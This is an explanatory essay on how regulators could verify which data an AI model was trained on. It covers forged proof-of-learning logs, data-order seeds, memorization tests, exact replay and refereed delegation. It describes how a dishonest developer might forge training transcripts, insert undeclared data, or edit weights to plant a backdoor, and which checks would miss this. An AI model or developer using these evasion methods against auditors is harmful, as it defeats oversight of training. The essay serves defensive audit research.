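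In the paper's experiments on standard models and datasets, the test distinguished the owner from attackers, including those using methods that had defeated earlier schemes. The separation was greater for larger models and more complex data. The verifier needs some test data of the same kind as the private training set, but never has to see the training set itself.

However, the test ranks competing claims, awarding ownership to the log that leads to the highest average accuracy. That suits a court with two claimants, but a regulator usually has one transcript and nothing to compare it with. The analysis also leaves out forgers willing to use more resources than honest training requires.

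### Could other data have produced the same weights?

A developer may want to falsify only a small part of its own model's training history, whereas a thief has to invent a history for someone else's model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* considers a developer that trained on a record and wants to make it look as if it didn't. In this attack, called data forging, the developer keeps its real checkpoints but reports different batches in place of those that contained the record. This can work because each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and different sets of examples can have nearly the same average.

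A forgery may require very few changes. In the CIFAR-10 runs, each image appears in one batch per epoch, so a developer who wanted to deny training on a single image would have to replace 200 of the 78,000 batches. A verifier that replayed random single steps would need about 900 checks for a 90 percent chance of testing at least one replaced batch. The unlearning paper concludes that a training log cannot formally prove the absence of a record. A developer can at most show that it followed a particular procedure designed for outside scrutiny.

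*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* applies the idea to membership inference, a way to guess from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. If a test correctly identifies a training record, the developer can deny using it by producing a forged log that leaves it out. The researchers report valid denials for at least 98.8 percent of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10. Reusing forged batches for many images took about a thousand times less computation than forging a separate log for each one.

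The method failed for outliers, which have few substitutes in the rest of the data. A developer could therefore deny using an ordinary photograph more easily than a very unusual one. This may help auditors looking for rare material, but the experiments did not cover the text used to train language models.

What counts as "valid" in these results depends on the tolerance. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much error a verifier should expect from hardware alone. They trained four networks, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text, and repeated each training step ten times. The largest error was about 0.000001 with standard 32-bit numbers and 0.0006 with bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format.

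The error from forged batches was usually far larger than the noise. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the noise in 32-bit training and about 100 times the noise with bfloat16. Replacing only one example in a batch of 100 produced a much smaller error. With bfloat16, it was sometimes no larger than the noise and sometimes about ten times larger.

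But the forger has to succeed every time the record appears. Early in training, a single example can greatly affect the gradient, and a good substitute is hard to find. In one 32-bit test, the forging error ranged from about 10 times to nearly 100,000 times the noise, depending on the image and the stage of training. Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier could detect the existing attacks.

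I find no conflict between these results once the tolerance is fixed.

The denials pass only if the tolerance is loose. A forged batch that missed by 0.01 would be easy to detect against noise of a millionth, but it would fall within the default tolerance in Jia and colleagues' code. This comparison is rough because the models and settings differ.

Choosing a tight tolerance is difficult when the verifier has different hardware from the developer. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a verifier that measures an error of 0.00000001 on its own GPU and sets its tolerance to that value. A log of honest training on another type of GPU can differ by 100 times as much, so the verifier would reject it. They also discuss the stricter position of Baluta and colleagues that a verifier should accept no error at all. This is feasible with the original hardware, software and seeds, but Suliman and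 colleagues consider it unrealistic as a general rule.

Even a zero tolerance would not prevent forgery if two different batches could produce exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues prove that this can't happen in a fully connected network (one in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer) when each batch has one example with an ordinary class label. With larger batches, they prove that infinitely many exact substitutes can exist. The substitutes they constructed were not valid images because the pixel values fell outside the permitted set. They conjecture that finding valid ones is computationally infeasible.

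### When the developer is the forger

Much of the reassuring evidence concerns thieves who claim to have trained a stolen model, rather than developers whose own models a regulator is examining. Fang and colleagues found no way to produce a genuine training path to a stolen model with little computation, but a developer already has a genuine path to its own model. Timestamps show who had a model first, which nobody disputes in the developer's case. The test by Chang and colleagues looks for signs that no real training took place, but the developer did train the model.

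The weaknesses in the tolerance matter more when a developer wants to hide only part of its training log, because it can falsify that part and leave the rest untouched, so nearly every segment will replay correctly. The developer also influences how much noise the verifier has to allow for. Large batches and low-precision numbers make data forging easier, but developers also have good reasons to use them. A verifier should therefore measure the noise itself, on the same type of hardware the developer used, and not rely on the developer's figure.

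Shavit's suggested commitment before training would also make a forged log much harder to produce, provided it fixed the order of the data. The developer would then have to choose the substitute batches before knowing which gradients they needed to match.

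## Can a verifier tell which data a model was trained on?

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle who trained a model. A regulator usually knows that already and wants to know what data the developer used. Shavit defined this as a separate problem, called proof-of-training-transcript. A solution specifies how the prover trains, what it reports, and how the verifier checks the resulting transcript. The verifier must accept the true transcript with high probability. It must reject any transcript that differs substantially from the true one, in its settings or in the number of data points inserted or deleted. The definition also includes the hardness F described earlier and an efficiency J, the longest time a check may take. A useful protocol has a small J and a large F.

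This is a stricter requirement than that of proof-of-learning, which can accept any genuine training path to the weights because any such path shows that somebody did the work. Proof-of-training-transcript accepts only the original path or one very close to it. The forger is also better equipped, since it starts with the true transcript and may spend more than the original run cost.

Shavit left the problem unsolved. Choi and colleagues took up a narrower version, proof-of-training-data, in which the prover must show which data produced the weights but need not prove every setting. They consider even this strictly harder than proof-of-learning. The size of the dataset determines how much computation the training took, so a protocol that proves the exact data also proves the amount of computation, but the reverse isn't true.

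### Uniqueness and faithfulness

A protocol for proving which data a model was trained on has to meet two conditions. The first, uniqueness, means the prover can't find a second dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. The second, faithfulness, means the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the listed data could not have produced.

In the earlier one-weight example, replay detected that the log with a false 5 was unfaithful. Replay can't detect a failure of uniqueness, such as the one shown by the shorter log with the single example 13.

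Uniqueness cannot be achieved without some restriction on how provers train, because a prover could claim that its finished weights were the random starting point and that it took no training steps. Faithfulness can fail through data addition, data subtraction, or the prover listing two consecutive checkpoints that are not connected by training.

### Making the data order depend on the data

A prover who wants a second transcript would normally choose the false data after seeing the weights. In the usual search for a substitute batch, as described by Suliman and colleagues, the forger draws many random batches from the data it is willing to admit to, computes the update each would produce, and keeps the batch whose update is closest to the real one. Suliman and colleagues also cite a proof that, as batches grow without limit, two datasets drawn from the same source can almost certainly stand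 in for each other. Because substitutes may exist, a verifier has to take away the prover's freedom to choose them.

Choi and colleagues do this by computing the random seed from the dataset itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{rand}\big)$$

The prover hashes each document, joins the hashes end to end, adds a random number, and hashes the result to get a seed. The random number lets the prover run several experiments on the same data. One public generator turns the seed into the initial weights, and another turns it into the order of the documents. The prover leaves the last documents in this order out of training, and they become a validation set that the prover didn't pick. A verifier can recompute all this from the hashes, without seeing the documents.

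Suppose a developer trained on a manual for writing exploits and wants the transcript to list a cookbook instead. The cookbook has a different hash, which changes the seed, and the new seed changes the initial weights and the position of every other document. The real checkpoints then no longer match the transcript. Changing a single bit of one document would have the same effect. The developer could retrain on the new dataset, but that run would end at different weights.

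A forger who makes up documents to push the weights in a chosen direction faces the same difficulty. To construct a document for step 5,000, the forger must know the weights at step 5,000. Those weights depend on the order of the data, which depends on the document. The forger can only guess and check, and there are far too many possible orders for that to work. Nobody currently knows how to make a document that would push the weights in that direction wherever it appeared in the order.

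The seed also replaces the statistical test of initial weights, which could reject an honest prover because of an unlucky draw. The verifier generates the initial weights from the seed and rejects the transcript if the reported ones don't match, so a prover can no longer hide training steps in the initial weights.

A dishonest prover could try many random seeds, hoping that training on an innocent dataset ends near the weights it wants to explain. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an impossible number of runs. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the function the network computes. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements. Common ways of drawing the initial weights don't favour any of them, so a new run is equally likely to end at any arrangement of a given solution. The argument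 requires these end points to lie far apart, which isn't always true. In a model with a single linear layer, for example, every run converges to nearly the same weights. Choi and colleagues leave open exactly which networks meet the requirement.

The argument also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which the paper acknowledges is only approximately true of real hash functions. I would worry more about the simpler question of whether the developer followed the order that the seed prescribes, which the verifier needs a way to test.

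### Does the checkpoint fit the listed data?

Language models predict a text slightly better just after training on it than they otherwise would. Choi and colleagues measure this with a memorization score, the average loss on the validation set $D_v$ minus the loss on the document $d$:

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

A positive score means that the model with weights $W$ predicts the document better than the average unseen text. Some documents are simply easy to predict, so the change between two checkpoints is more informative:

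$$\Delta_{\mathcal{M}}(d, i) = \mathcal{M}(d, W_i) - \mathcal{M}(d, W_{i-1})$$

For example, suppose the validation loss falls from 3.25 to 3.20 over a segment, while the loss on one document falls from 3.22 to 3.05. The document's score then rises from 0.03 to 0.15. The increase of 0.12 suggests that the document, or something very like it, was in the segment's data.

In the GPT-2 experiment, the average score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then declined gradually as the model trained on other texts. The pattern persisted when the researchers trained for two epochs, but disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a data order the run hadn't used.

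The researchers also looked for the effect in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. EleutherAI, which publishes these language models, released the exact order of their training data. The effect was clearer in the larger models, where a sample of 0.1 percent of the data was enough to show it. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is small. In the last checkpoints of the 70-million-weight model, the jumps for training documents and unseen documents largely overlapped, but the pattern was still clear in the 1-billion-weight model. The clearer effect in larger models is encouraging because regulators would want to use the method on much larger ones, although nobody can extrapolate safely from 1 billion weights to the largest current systems.

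To check the data order, the verifier computes the median jump at a checkpoint across documents from the whole training set. It then samples documents that the claimed order places in the preceding segment and counts how many have a jump above that median. If the claimed order were unrelated to the real one, each document would have an even chance of exceeding the median, and 65 or more out of 100 would do so only about once in 570 tries. The verifier can pool the counts from all checkpoints, so it needs few documents from each.

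The test can identify the segment in which a document was used, but not the step. The prover has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch, because with only one segment every order would look the same. If a developer shuffled documents within a segment, only replay would reveal it.

### How much of the listed data could be missing?

If the prover has subtracted data, the skipped documents should behave like unseen ones. Choi and colleagues use this to estimate how many documents could have been skipped.

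The verifier first looks at the jumps for the validation documents and finds the value that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. It then works out what fraction of the segment's listed documents fall below this value. The paper calls this the "fraction below quantile", or FBQ. If the prover really trained on all the listed documents, very few will fall that low. If it skipped a fraction $\kappa$ of them, about a tenth of the skipped ones will:

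$$\text{FBQ}(\text{listed}) = (1-\kappa)\,\text{FBQ}(\text{trained}) + \kappa\,\text{FBQ}(D_v) \ge \kappa\,\text{FBQ}(D_v)$$

Dividing by the validation fraction gives an upper limit on the missing share:

$$\kappa \le \lambda = \frac{\text{FBQ}(\text{listed})}{\text{FBQ}(D_v)}$$

If 5 of 1,000 sampled documents fall below the threshold, then $\lambda = 0.005/0.1 = 0.05$, and at most about 5 percent of the listed data can be missing. If the prover had skipped half the data, we would expect at least 50 of the 1,000 to fall below the threshold, and $\lambda$ to be 0.5 or more.

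A high $\lambda$ is a reason to replay the segment, but it doesn't prove that anything is missing, because honest training sometimes leaves little trace. A low $\lambda$ is stronger evidence, but it depends on the sample and on the assumption that the loss on skipped documents changes as it does on validation documents. That assumption seems reasonable if the prover skipped documents at random. If it skipped one distinctive kind, such as refusals to dangerous requests, the loss on those documents might fall anyway because the model learned from similar texts. A careful verifier would run the test separately on each category it cares about.

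### Choosing what to replay

Choi and colleagues combine these tools into one procedure. The verifier first confirms that the checkpoints end at the model in question, derives the seed from the data hashes, and compares the initial weights. It then runs inexpensive tests on every segment:

- Do the sampled documents fit the prescribed order?
- Is $\lambda$ small enough?
- Does the validation loss change smoothly?
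- Did the weights move about as far as in neighbouring segments?

If the data order fails its test, the verifier checks a larger sample, and if that fails too, investigates further or rejects the transcript. The verifier adds any segment that fails one of the other tests to a list for replay.

The verifier also adds some randomly chosen segments to the list and replays them to see how large a normal movement is. This is needed because if the prover had added undeclared data to every segment, every movement would be unusually large and no segment would stand out from its neighbours.

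For the replay itself, the verifier divides the reproduction error by the average of the replayed and reported movements:

$$\frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)} < \epsilon$$

Here $\hat W_i$ is the replayed checkpoint and $W_i$ is the reported one. This test catches the tiny forged steps that passed under a fixed tolerance. In the earlier example, the ratio is about 0.03 for the honest segment and about 2 for the forged one, which is above any reasonable $\epsilon$.

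The tests that come before replay take little computation. With a 1 percent sample, the verifier computes losses for the listed documents at two checkpoints, and for equally large samples of validation documents and of documents from the whole training set. That amounts to 4 percent of the data. Computing a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text, so the total is about 1.3 percent of the original training computation. Replaying just one of GPT-2's 18 segments takes another 5.6 percent, so the total stays at 1.3 percent only if the verifier finds nothing suspicious and makes no random replays.

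### How the tests responded to forged transcripts

The first forgery joined two separate GPT-2 runs after the ninth checkpoint. A prover could use this to train the second run on any data and report only the part after the join. The distance between the two checkpoints at the join was far larger than the normal distance between consecutive checkpoints, as Jia and colleagues had found with their own joined logs. The verifier could also detect the join without retraining. In a real run, a checkpoint still has slightly raised scores for data from several segments back, but after the join these raised scores ended abruptly.

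A forger can avoid the large jump by filling the gap with invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of the checkpoints at either end. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 up to the fifth checkpoint and interpolated from there to the final weights. They could make the validation loss follow the same curve as in honest training by choosing the averages carefully. But averaging uses no data, so the documents listed for each segment showed no peak at the matching checkpoint. A 1 percent sample was enough to see this. An interpolation between the 67th and 80th checkpoints of the 1-billion-weight Pythia model failed in the same way. A forger could briefly train each invented checkpoint on the listed data to produce the missing peak. Choi and colleagues expect this would move the weights conspicuously far, but they did not test it.

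The data subtraction test compared GPT-2 training segments with nothing missing to segments that left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the listed data, using 20 random seeds. The value of $\lambda$ was low for honest segments and consistently higher for the others, even at 5 percent. The limit was also tight for the two larger Pythia models, but it was too loose to be useful for the smallest one, so a verifier using it for that model would have to replay many honest segments. In the largest model, $\lambda$ was only about 0.05 for an honest segment of 5,000 steps, which suggests that developers could save checkpoints less often without making the test useless.

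Choi and colleagues say that their methods defeat every published attack on proof-of-learning, but the support for this is uneven. They did not test forgeries that rely on altered training images or a specially chosen starting point, because they think the seed prevents these. Their argument is good, but they did not confirm it by experiment. For the other attacks, they tried a range of forgeries and showed that each failed, which is the kind of evidence that had proved too weak for proof-of-learning. Choi and colleagues describe their tests only as heuristics and an "opening proposal".

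### Data that the transcript leaves out

Data addition is much harder to detect than data subtraction. The verifier can check whether the checkpoint fits each document listed in the transcript, but it has no list of the documents the prover left out of it. The prover can train on all the declared data in the right order and insert undeclared data along the way. The seed doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the order of the declared data.

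Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding data to the first, tenth or last segment of the GPT-2 run. In one version they added 50 percent more text from the same source, and in another they added 5 percent of a different kind of data, code from GitHub. The memorization test on a 1 percent sample could not distinguish either version from honest training.

The added data did leave an indirect trace. More training moves the weights further, so the weights changed more in the altered segments than in neighbouring ones. Replaying the altered segments also produced different final weights from those reported. In the smallest Pythia model, replay also detected a smaller addition, equal to 1/32 of a segment.

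These amounts are still large. Five percent of a GPT-2 segment is about 25 million tokens, roughly the length of 200 novels, and all of it went into one segment. The preprint described replay as able to detect "even small amounts of data addition". The peer-reviewed version by Choi and colleagues is more cautious, saying that a significant amount of extra data, or data of a different kind, moves the weights further. It adds that the verifier has to know how far the weights should have moved to recognize an unusually large movement, and that estimating this may itself require replaying some segments.

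A prover can try to keep the movement normal by leaving out as much declared data as it adds, but the subtraction test should then find the gap. The smallest gap in the experiments was 5 percent, so a much smaller swap might pass both tests. The prover could also shrink the movement by lowering the learning rate for a while without reporting it. Choi and colleagues don't know whether it could do this without harming the model.

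Replaying random segments helps detect undeclared data spread over much of the run, but it rarely finds a single altered segment. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments would go undetected.

Whether this matters depends on the rule. The tests are fairly good at showing that data were included, which is what a regulator needs when checking that a developer did at least a stated amount of safety training. Checking that a model never saw instructions for making weapons requires showing that data were excluded. A transcript can give real evidence against large undeclared datasets, but it can't rule out a short manual, a single copyrighted book, or the few examples needed for a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) make the same objection to memorization tests and propose a scheme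 that they say can answer both kinds of question exactly.

A verifier with a particular text in mind is in a better position, because it can compute the memorization score for that text at every checkpoint and look for a sudden jump. Choi and colleagues did not test this use. A jump would be a good reason to replay the training segment where it occurred, but the absence of a jump would be weak evidence that the text wasn't used, because the model may have learned little from a single exposure.

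A prover could edit the finished weights directly, without using any data, and a small edit can be enough to insert a backdoor. The tests can't detect such an edit if it falls within ordinary hardware noise. Forgers might also combine attacks that fail individually. Another weakness is that the seed requires the prover to have the dataset before training starts. If data arrive in large batches, the prover can compute a new seed for each batch, but this doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data as it trains.

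The procedure also requires the prover to show the verifier its data, weights and code. Shavit suggests doing this inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The prover would first give the verifier only hashes of the files, then load the files themselves into the cluster for the check. The cluster would have to reproduce segments of the training run, which may be difficult if the developer used rare or proprietary hardware. To get around this, Choi and colleagues suggest that the prover rerun a chosen segment on its own machines and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The verifier would then test those shorter segments and repeat the process until it had one short enough to replay.

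### What can outsiders learn without a transcript?

A developer may refuse to hand over a training transcript. Some newer methods can work without one, using the finished model or sometimes text that it wrote. They need less cooperation from the developer, but they usually need information from someone else.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that the order of the training data leaves a detectable trace in the final model, because models assign slightly higher probabilities to texts from late in training than to texts from early on. (A palimpsest is a manuscript on which someone has written over an earlier text.) In their setup, a developer, Alice, suspects that Bob built his model from hers. She has her training data and knows the order in which it was used. She queries Bob's model for the probability it assigns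 to each text in a sample of this data, ranks the texts by probability, and measures how closely this ranking matches her training order.

If Alice shuffled her data at random and Bob's model is independent of hers, the two rankings should be unrelated. The verifier can then calculate exactly how often a given level of agreement would arise by chance, whatever the texts are about. Even for a model tested on its own training data, the correlation is very weak, between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough texts. Using an unrelated model to correct for texts that are easy to predict anyway cut the number of queries needed by a factor of ten.

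Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) from Pythia and OLMo, another family with public training data. The original models had between 1 and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of a chance result was around one in a hundred million or lower. Three of the models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so Bob may have to damage his model to escape detection. The trace also remained in an OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the epoch under test.

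Using this method on a model's finished weights, researchers also found that a published claim about its training data was almost certainly wrong. EleutherAI documented one Pythia model, with 2.8 billion weights, as trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates. But the model's probabilities matched the order of the version with duplicates, a match with about a one in $10^{60}$ chance of arising by coincidence. Researchers could run this test only because EleutherAI had published the order of both datasets.

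A regulator could use the method most directly to expose a developer that claims to have started from random weights but secretly started from someone else's open model. The method can also support a developer's own account. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to publish all its data could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, and let others run the test on that. But the calculation assumes that the disclosed order came from a random shuffle. A dishonest developer could instead sort documents by how well its finished model predicts them and present the result as its training order. The test would then show excellent agreement, but that agreement wouldn't be evidence of how the model was trained. Computing the shuffle's random seed from the data would prevent this, because the developer couldn't choose the order afterwards.

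When Alice has only text that Bob published, the task is harder. She can count the short word sequences that the text shares with different stages of her training data, but this takes several hundred thousand tokens of text. She can also repeat the last part of her model's training on reshuffled data and check whether Bob's text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. This second method worked for small models with as few as 320 tokens, but it stopped working once Bob had fine-tuned his copy on about 1 percent as much data as Alice used.

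*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for inferring what data a model was fine-tuned on. It uses gradients to select the public web documents that best account for the difference between the model's weights before and after fine-tuning. On a task of sorting news articles by topic, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for randomly selected documents and an expert benchmark of 88 percent. The method works even if none of the real training data are among the candidates, so it can suggest to an investigator what kind of material a developer used, but it can't show that the developer used any particular document. In a way, this illustrates the uniqueness problem, since a model can learn much the same thing from quite different documents.

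A publisher who wants to prove that a developer used its work can run an ordinary membership inference test, which may find that a model predicts an article suspiciously well. But nobody knows how well the model would have predicted the article without training on it, and comparison texts chosen afterwards always differ from the article in some way that might explain the result. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that such tests therefore can't count as proof.

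The paper recommends that publishers plant evidence in advance. A publisher generates, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random, and hides it in a web page as a "canary". If the developer never trained on the page, there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model predicts the planted string best. Watermarks in the published text can serve the same purpose, and so can extracting a long passage of the work from the model. All three methods can show, without the developer's help, that a model was trained on the data, but they can't show that it wasn't, because the model may have retained too little of it to detect.

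## Can replaying training be made exact and cheap enough for large models?

Choi and colleagues treated hardware noise as irreducible. The replay checks described so far all tolerate some of it, and forgers can exploit that tolerance. If a replay reproduced the reported weights exactly, the verifier could set the tolerance to zero and compare hashes. Researchers have since achieved exact replay on single GPUs, but training took from about 1.2 times to several times as long. Large developers train on thousands of chips at once, and no one has yet demonstrated exact replay at that scale.

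### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most of the numbers used in training in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every operation. Suppose a chip keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, the first sum, 1.004, rounds to 1.00, and the second 0.004 is lost in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total of 1.008 rounds to 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. In an extreme case from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1.

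Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. A GPU splits these sums among thousands of threads and then combines the partial results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains why the order of addition varies between chip types. GPUs have different numbers of computing units, so they divide the sums differently. They also have different amounts of fast memory, which affects when each piece of work runs.

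Srivastava and colleagues trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings. The weights diverged between types, but repeated runs on one type gave identical results. The simplest remedy is therefore for the verifier to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the prover. This still requires care with the settings, because some routines vary from run to run on a single GPU, as happened with the image classifiers in *SciCheck*.

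Batch size can also change the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, examines why language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Most kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) give the same result when repeated on the same input. But the result for one item can depend on how many others the GPU processes alongside it, and a busy server groups users' requests into batches of varying size. A training transcript fixes the batches, which removes this source of variation. However, a verifier with fewer chips than the prover may have to process each batch in smaller pieces, which can also change the results.

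### Three ways to remove the noise

Srivastava and colleagues have the prover train at a higher precision than the finished model needs and round the result of each layer. In their tests, the chips calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits. The noise is mostly in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes it, but not when two chips get results on either side of a rounding boundary. If the prover's chip computes 2.3449 and the verifier's computes 2.3451, rounding to two decimals gives 2.34 and 2.35, and the difference then spreads through the rest of the training. The prover therefore logs that it rounded down, and the verifier rounds down too.

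The verifier can't copy every rounding decision, though. Suppose the prover gets 2.3401 and rounds it down to 2.34. If the verifier gets 2.3399, it should also end up at 2.34, but rounding down would give 2.33. The prover therefore logs a direction only for values near a rounding boundary and marks all the others "ignore".

With this method, every pairing of the three GPU types produced identical weights, both when training a 23-million-weight ResNet-50 and when fine-tuning a 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare. The method made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the prover and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

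The main drawback is the size of the log. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 megabytes per step after compression, although the verifier needed only a few of every hundred million entries. Nobody can yet predict which ones, so the prover has to keep them all. The log also grows with batch size, and the test used batches of only 512 tokens. The GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues used batches 960 times as large. At the same rate per token, its log would take up roughly 350 terabytes, while the model's weights take up half a gigabyte.

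A dishonest prover that knows which GPU the verifier will use could also work out where the verifier will follow the log, then choose the rounding directions that lead to the model it prefers. Every such model would still come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues doubt that a prover could plant a chosen backdoor this way, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

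*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing guarantees the noise will stay in the extra digits. The team, mostly from the computing company Gensyn, instead fixes the order of arithmetic. Their software library, RepOps, adds the terms within each entry of a matrix one by one in a set order. A GPU can still compute different entries in parallel, because they don't affect one another. Any chip that follows the same arithmetic standard then gets exactly the same result.

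The slowdown depends heavily on the model and the chip. A Llama model with 1 billion weights took 67 percent longer to train on a 40-gigabyte A100 GPU, but 374 percent longer on a 16-gigabyte T4. DistilBERT, which has only 66 million weights, took about 260 to 310 percent longer. The slowdown may be smaller for larger models, because large matrices have enough independent entries to keep a GPU busy even when it computes the sum for each entry serially.

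These figures compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit training. Developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, but GPUs follow the arithmetic standard less consistently at that precision, and RepOps supports only 32 bits so far. The 67 percent slowdown would add two months to a three-month run, and the slowdown would be greater for a developer who had to give up 16-bit training.

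Thinking Machines Lab addressed the batch-size problem by rewriting the kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. Willison (2025) notes that the company used these batch-invariant kernels to run Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, deterministically. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on the same kernels in SGLang, a program for running language models. The kernels slow down running a model, but that slowdown doesn't show how much they would slow training, which also has to compute gradients. The kernels alone also don't make different types of chip produce identical results.

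When replay is exact, a single undeclared document in a replayed segment will almost always change the hash, however little it moves the weights. This makes exact replay far more sensitive than the memorization tests, which missed much larger additions. But it checks only the segments the verifier selects, and it can't rule out that a different dataset would produce the same weights.

### Settling a dispute with one small calculation

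Exact arithmetic also lets someone with very little computing power of their own check a training run. Arun and colleagues do this with refereed delegation, a method from earlier work in cryptography. Two parties run the same training program from the same initial weights and send hashes of their results to a referee. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result. If they differ, there must be a first step where the parties started with the same weights and ended with different ones.

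To find that step, each party sends the hashes of, say, 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee identifies the first checkpoint that differs, and both parties rerun the training between the last matching checkpoint and that one, saving checkpoints more often. In a run of 18,000 steps, the first comparison narrows the dispute to 900 steps, the second to 45, the third to two or three, and the fourth to one. Altogether, each party reruns less than 6 percent of its training. Starting with 100 checkpoints reduces this to about 1 percent, but for a model with 8 billion weights it increases storage from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

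A single step of a large model may still be too much computation for the referee, so the parties then break the step into individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication. Each party hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation. These hashes form a Merkle tree whose root is the checkpoint hash from the first phase, so neither party can change its account halfway through.

The referee looks for the first operation on which the two records differ. If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's specification. If they disagree about an input, it checks which version appears in the part of the record that both accept. It recomputes the operation only if they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

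The parties do far more work because two of them have to run the whole program. The total computation is therefore at least double that of ordinary training, and RepOps adds to it. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the original computation, compared with at least 10,000 times for a cryptographic proof.

The method guarantees that an honest party will win any dispute, so only one party needs to be honest. If all of them submit the same false result, there is no disagreement to trigger a dispute, and the referee accepts the result. Arun and colleagues therefore want a large pool of computing companies that are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre.

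Rival states may meet the honesty requirement better than commercial providers do. A state that reruns its rival's training has a strong incentive to expose a lie and little incentive to help conceal it. The state being checked is also protected, because the referee would reject a false accusation.

The second state could repeat the run only if it had the first state's data, code and initial weights, as well as enough computing power. Handing over the data, code and weights would reveal most of the first state's secrets to a rival. A neutral agency could do the rerun instead, but both states would have to trust it to be honest and to keep their secrets. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for commercial models, since their scheme works only if the developer is willing to show the auditor the weights.

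### Recording the training as it happens

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, largely avoids the problem of differing hardware by replaying steps on the prover's own chips, moments after the original step. A recording program runs alongside the training and writes a certificate. The verifier checks the certificate without retraining anything, which takes far less computing power than ordinary replay.

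At every training step, the recording program does the following:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and hashes of the batch.
2. After the update, it records the new fingerprint and the new optimizer hash.
3. It uses a hash of the record so far to make a random draw, which selects about 1 percent of steps for checking.
4. If the draw selects the step, the program reruns it from the saved state and compares the results.

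The draw comes after the program has recorded the result, so a prover can't cheat only on the steps that will go unchecked. The prover also can't keep restarting the training until the draws happen to miss its false steps, because the verifier allows one attempt per certificate and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

Each record is signed and contains a hash of the previous record. The program uses each signing key once and derives the next key from it. Altering an old record would break the chain, and the key that signed it is no longer available to sign a replacement. The certificate also fixes the compiled code for a training step and limits its size, because a prover could otherwise hide undeclared data in that code.

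Hashing all the weights at every step would take too long, so Liu and Sharma multiply each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hash the product. Suppose a row of the weight matrix contains two weights, both equal to 5, and the product for that row is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, which is 7. Changing either weight alone changes the product, but changing them to 9 and 2 leaves it at 7, so the hash stays the same.

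If the narrow matrix has $l$ columns, any change that the fingerprint misses must alter at least $l+1$ weights in the same row. So a prover can't hide a change to just a few weights, and a spot check is more likely to catch a change that alters more of them.

### Proving that a text was or wasn't used

The certificate is meant to let a verifier check whether a particular passage was included in the training data or excluded from it. The program records a short hash of every stretch of a fixed number of tokens in the data. The verifier computes the passage's hashes and looks for them in the certificate. A missing hash is evidence that the prover didn't train on the passage, provided that the certificate covers every update to the weights and the starting weights didn't already contain the information.

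However, the lookup finds only exact matches. It would miss a paraphrase, a translation, or a copy with small changes scattered throughout, because their hashes would be different. The certificate could help show that a developer didn't train on the questions in a published benchmark, but it would be much weaker evidence that a model was never trained on instructions for making a weapon, since the same instructions can be written in many ways.

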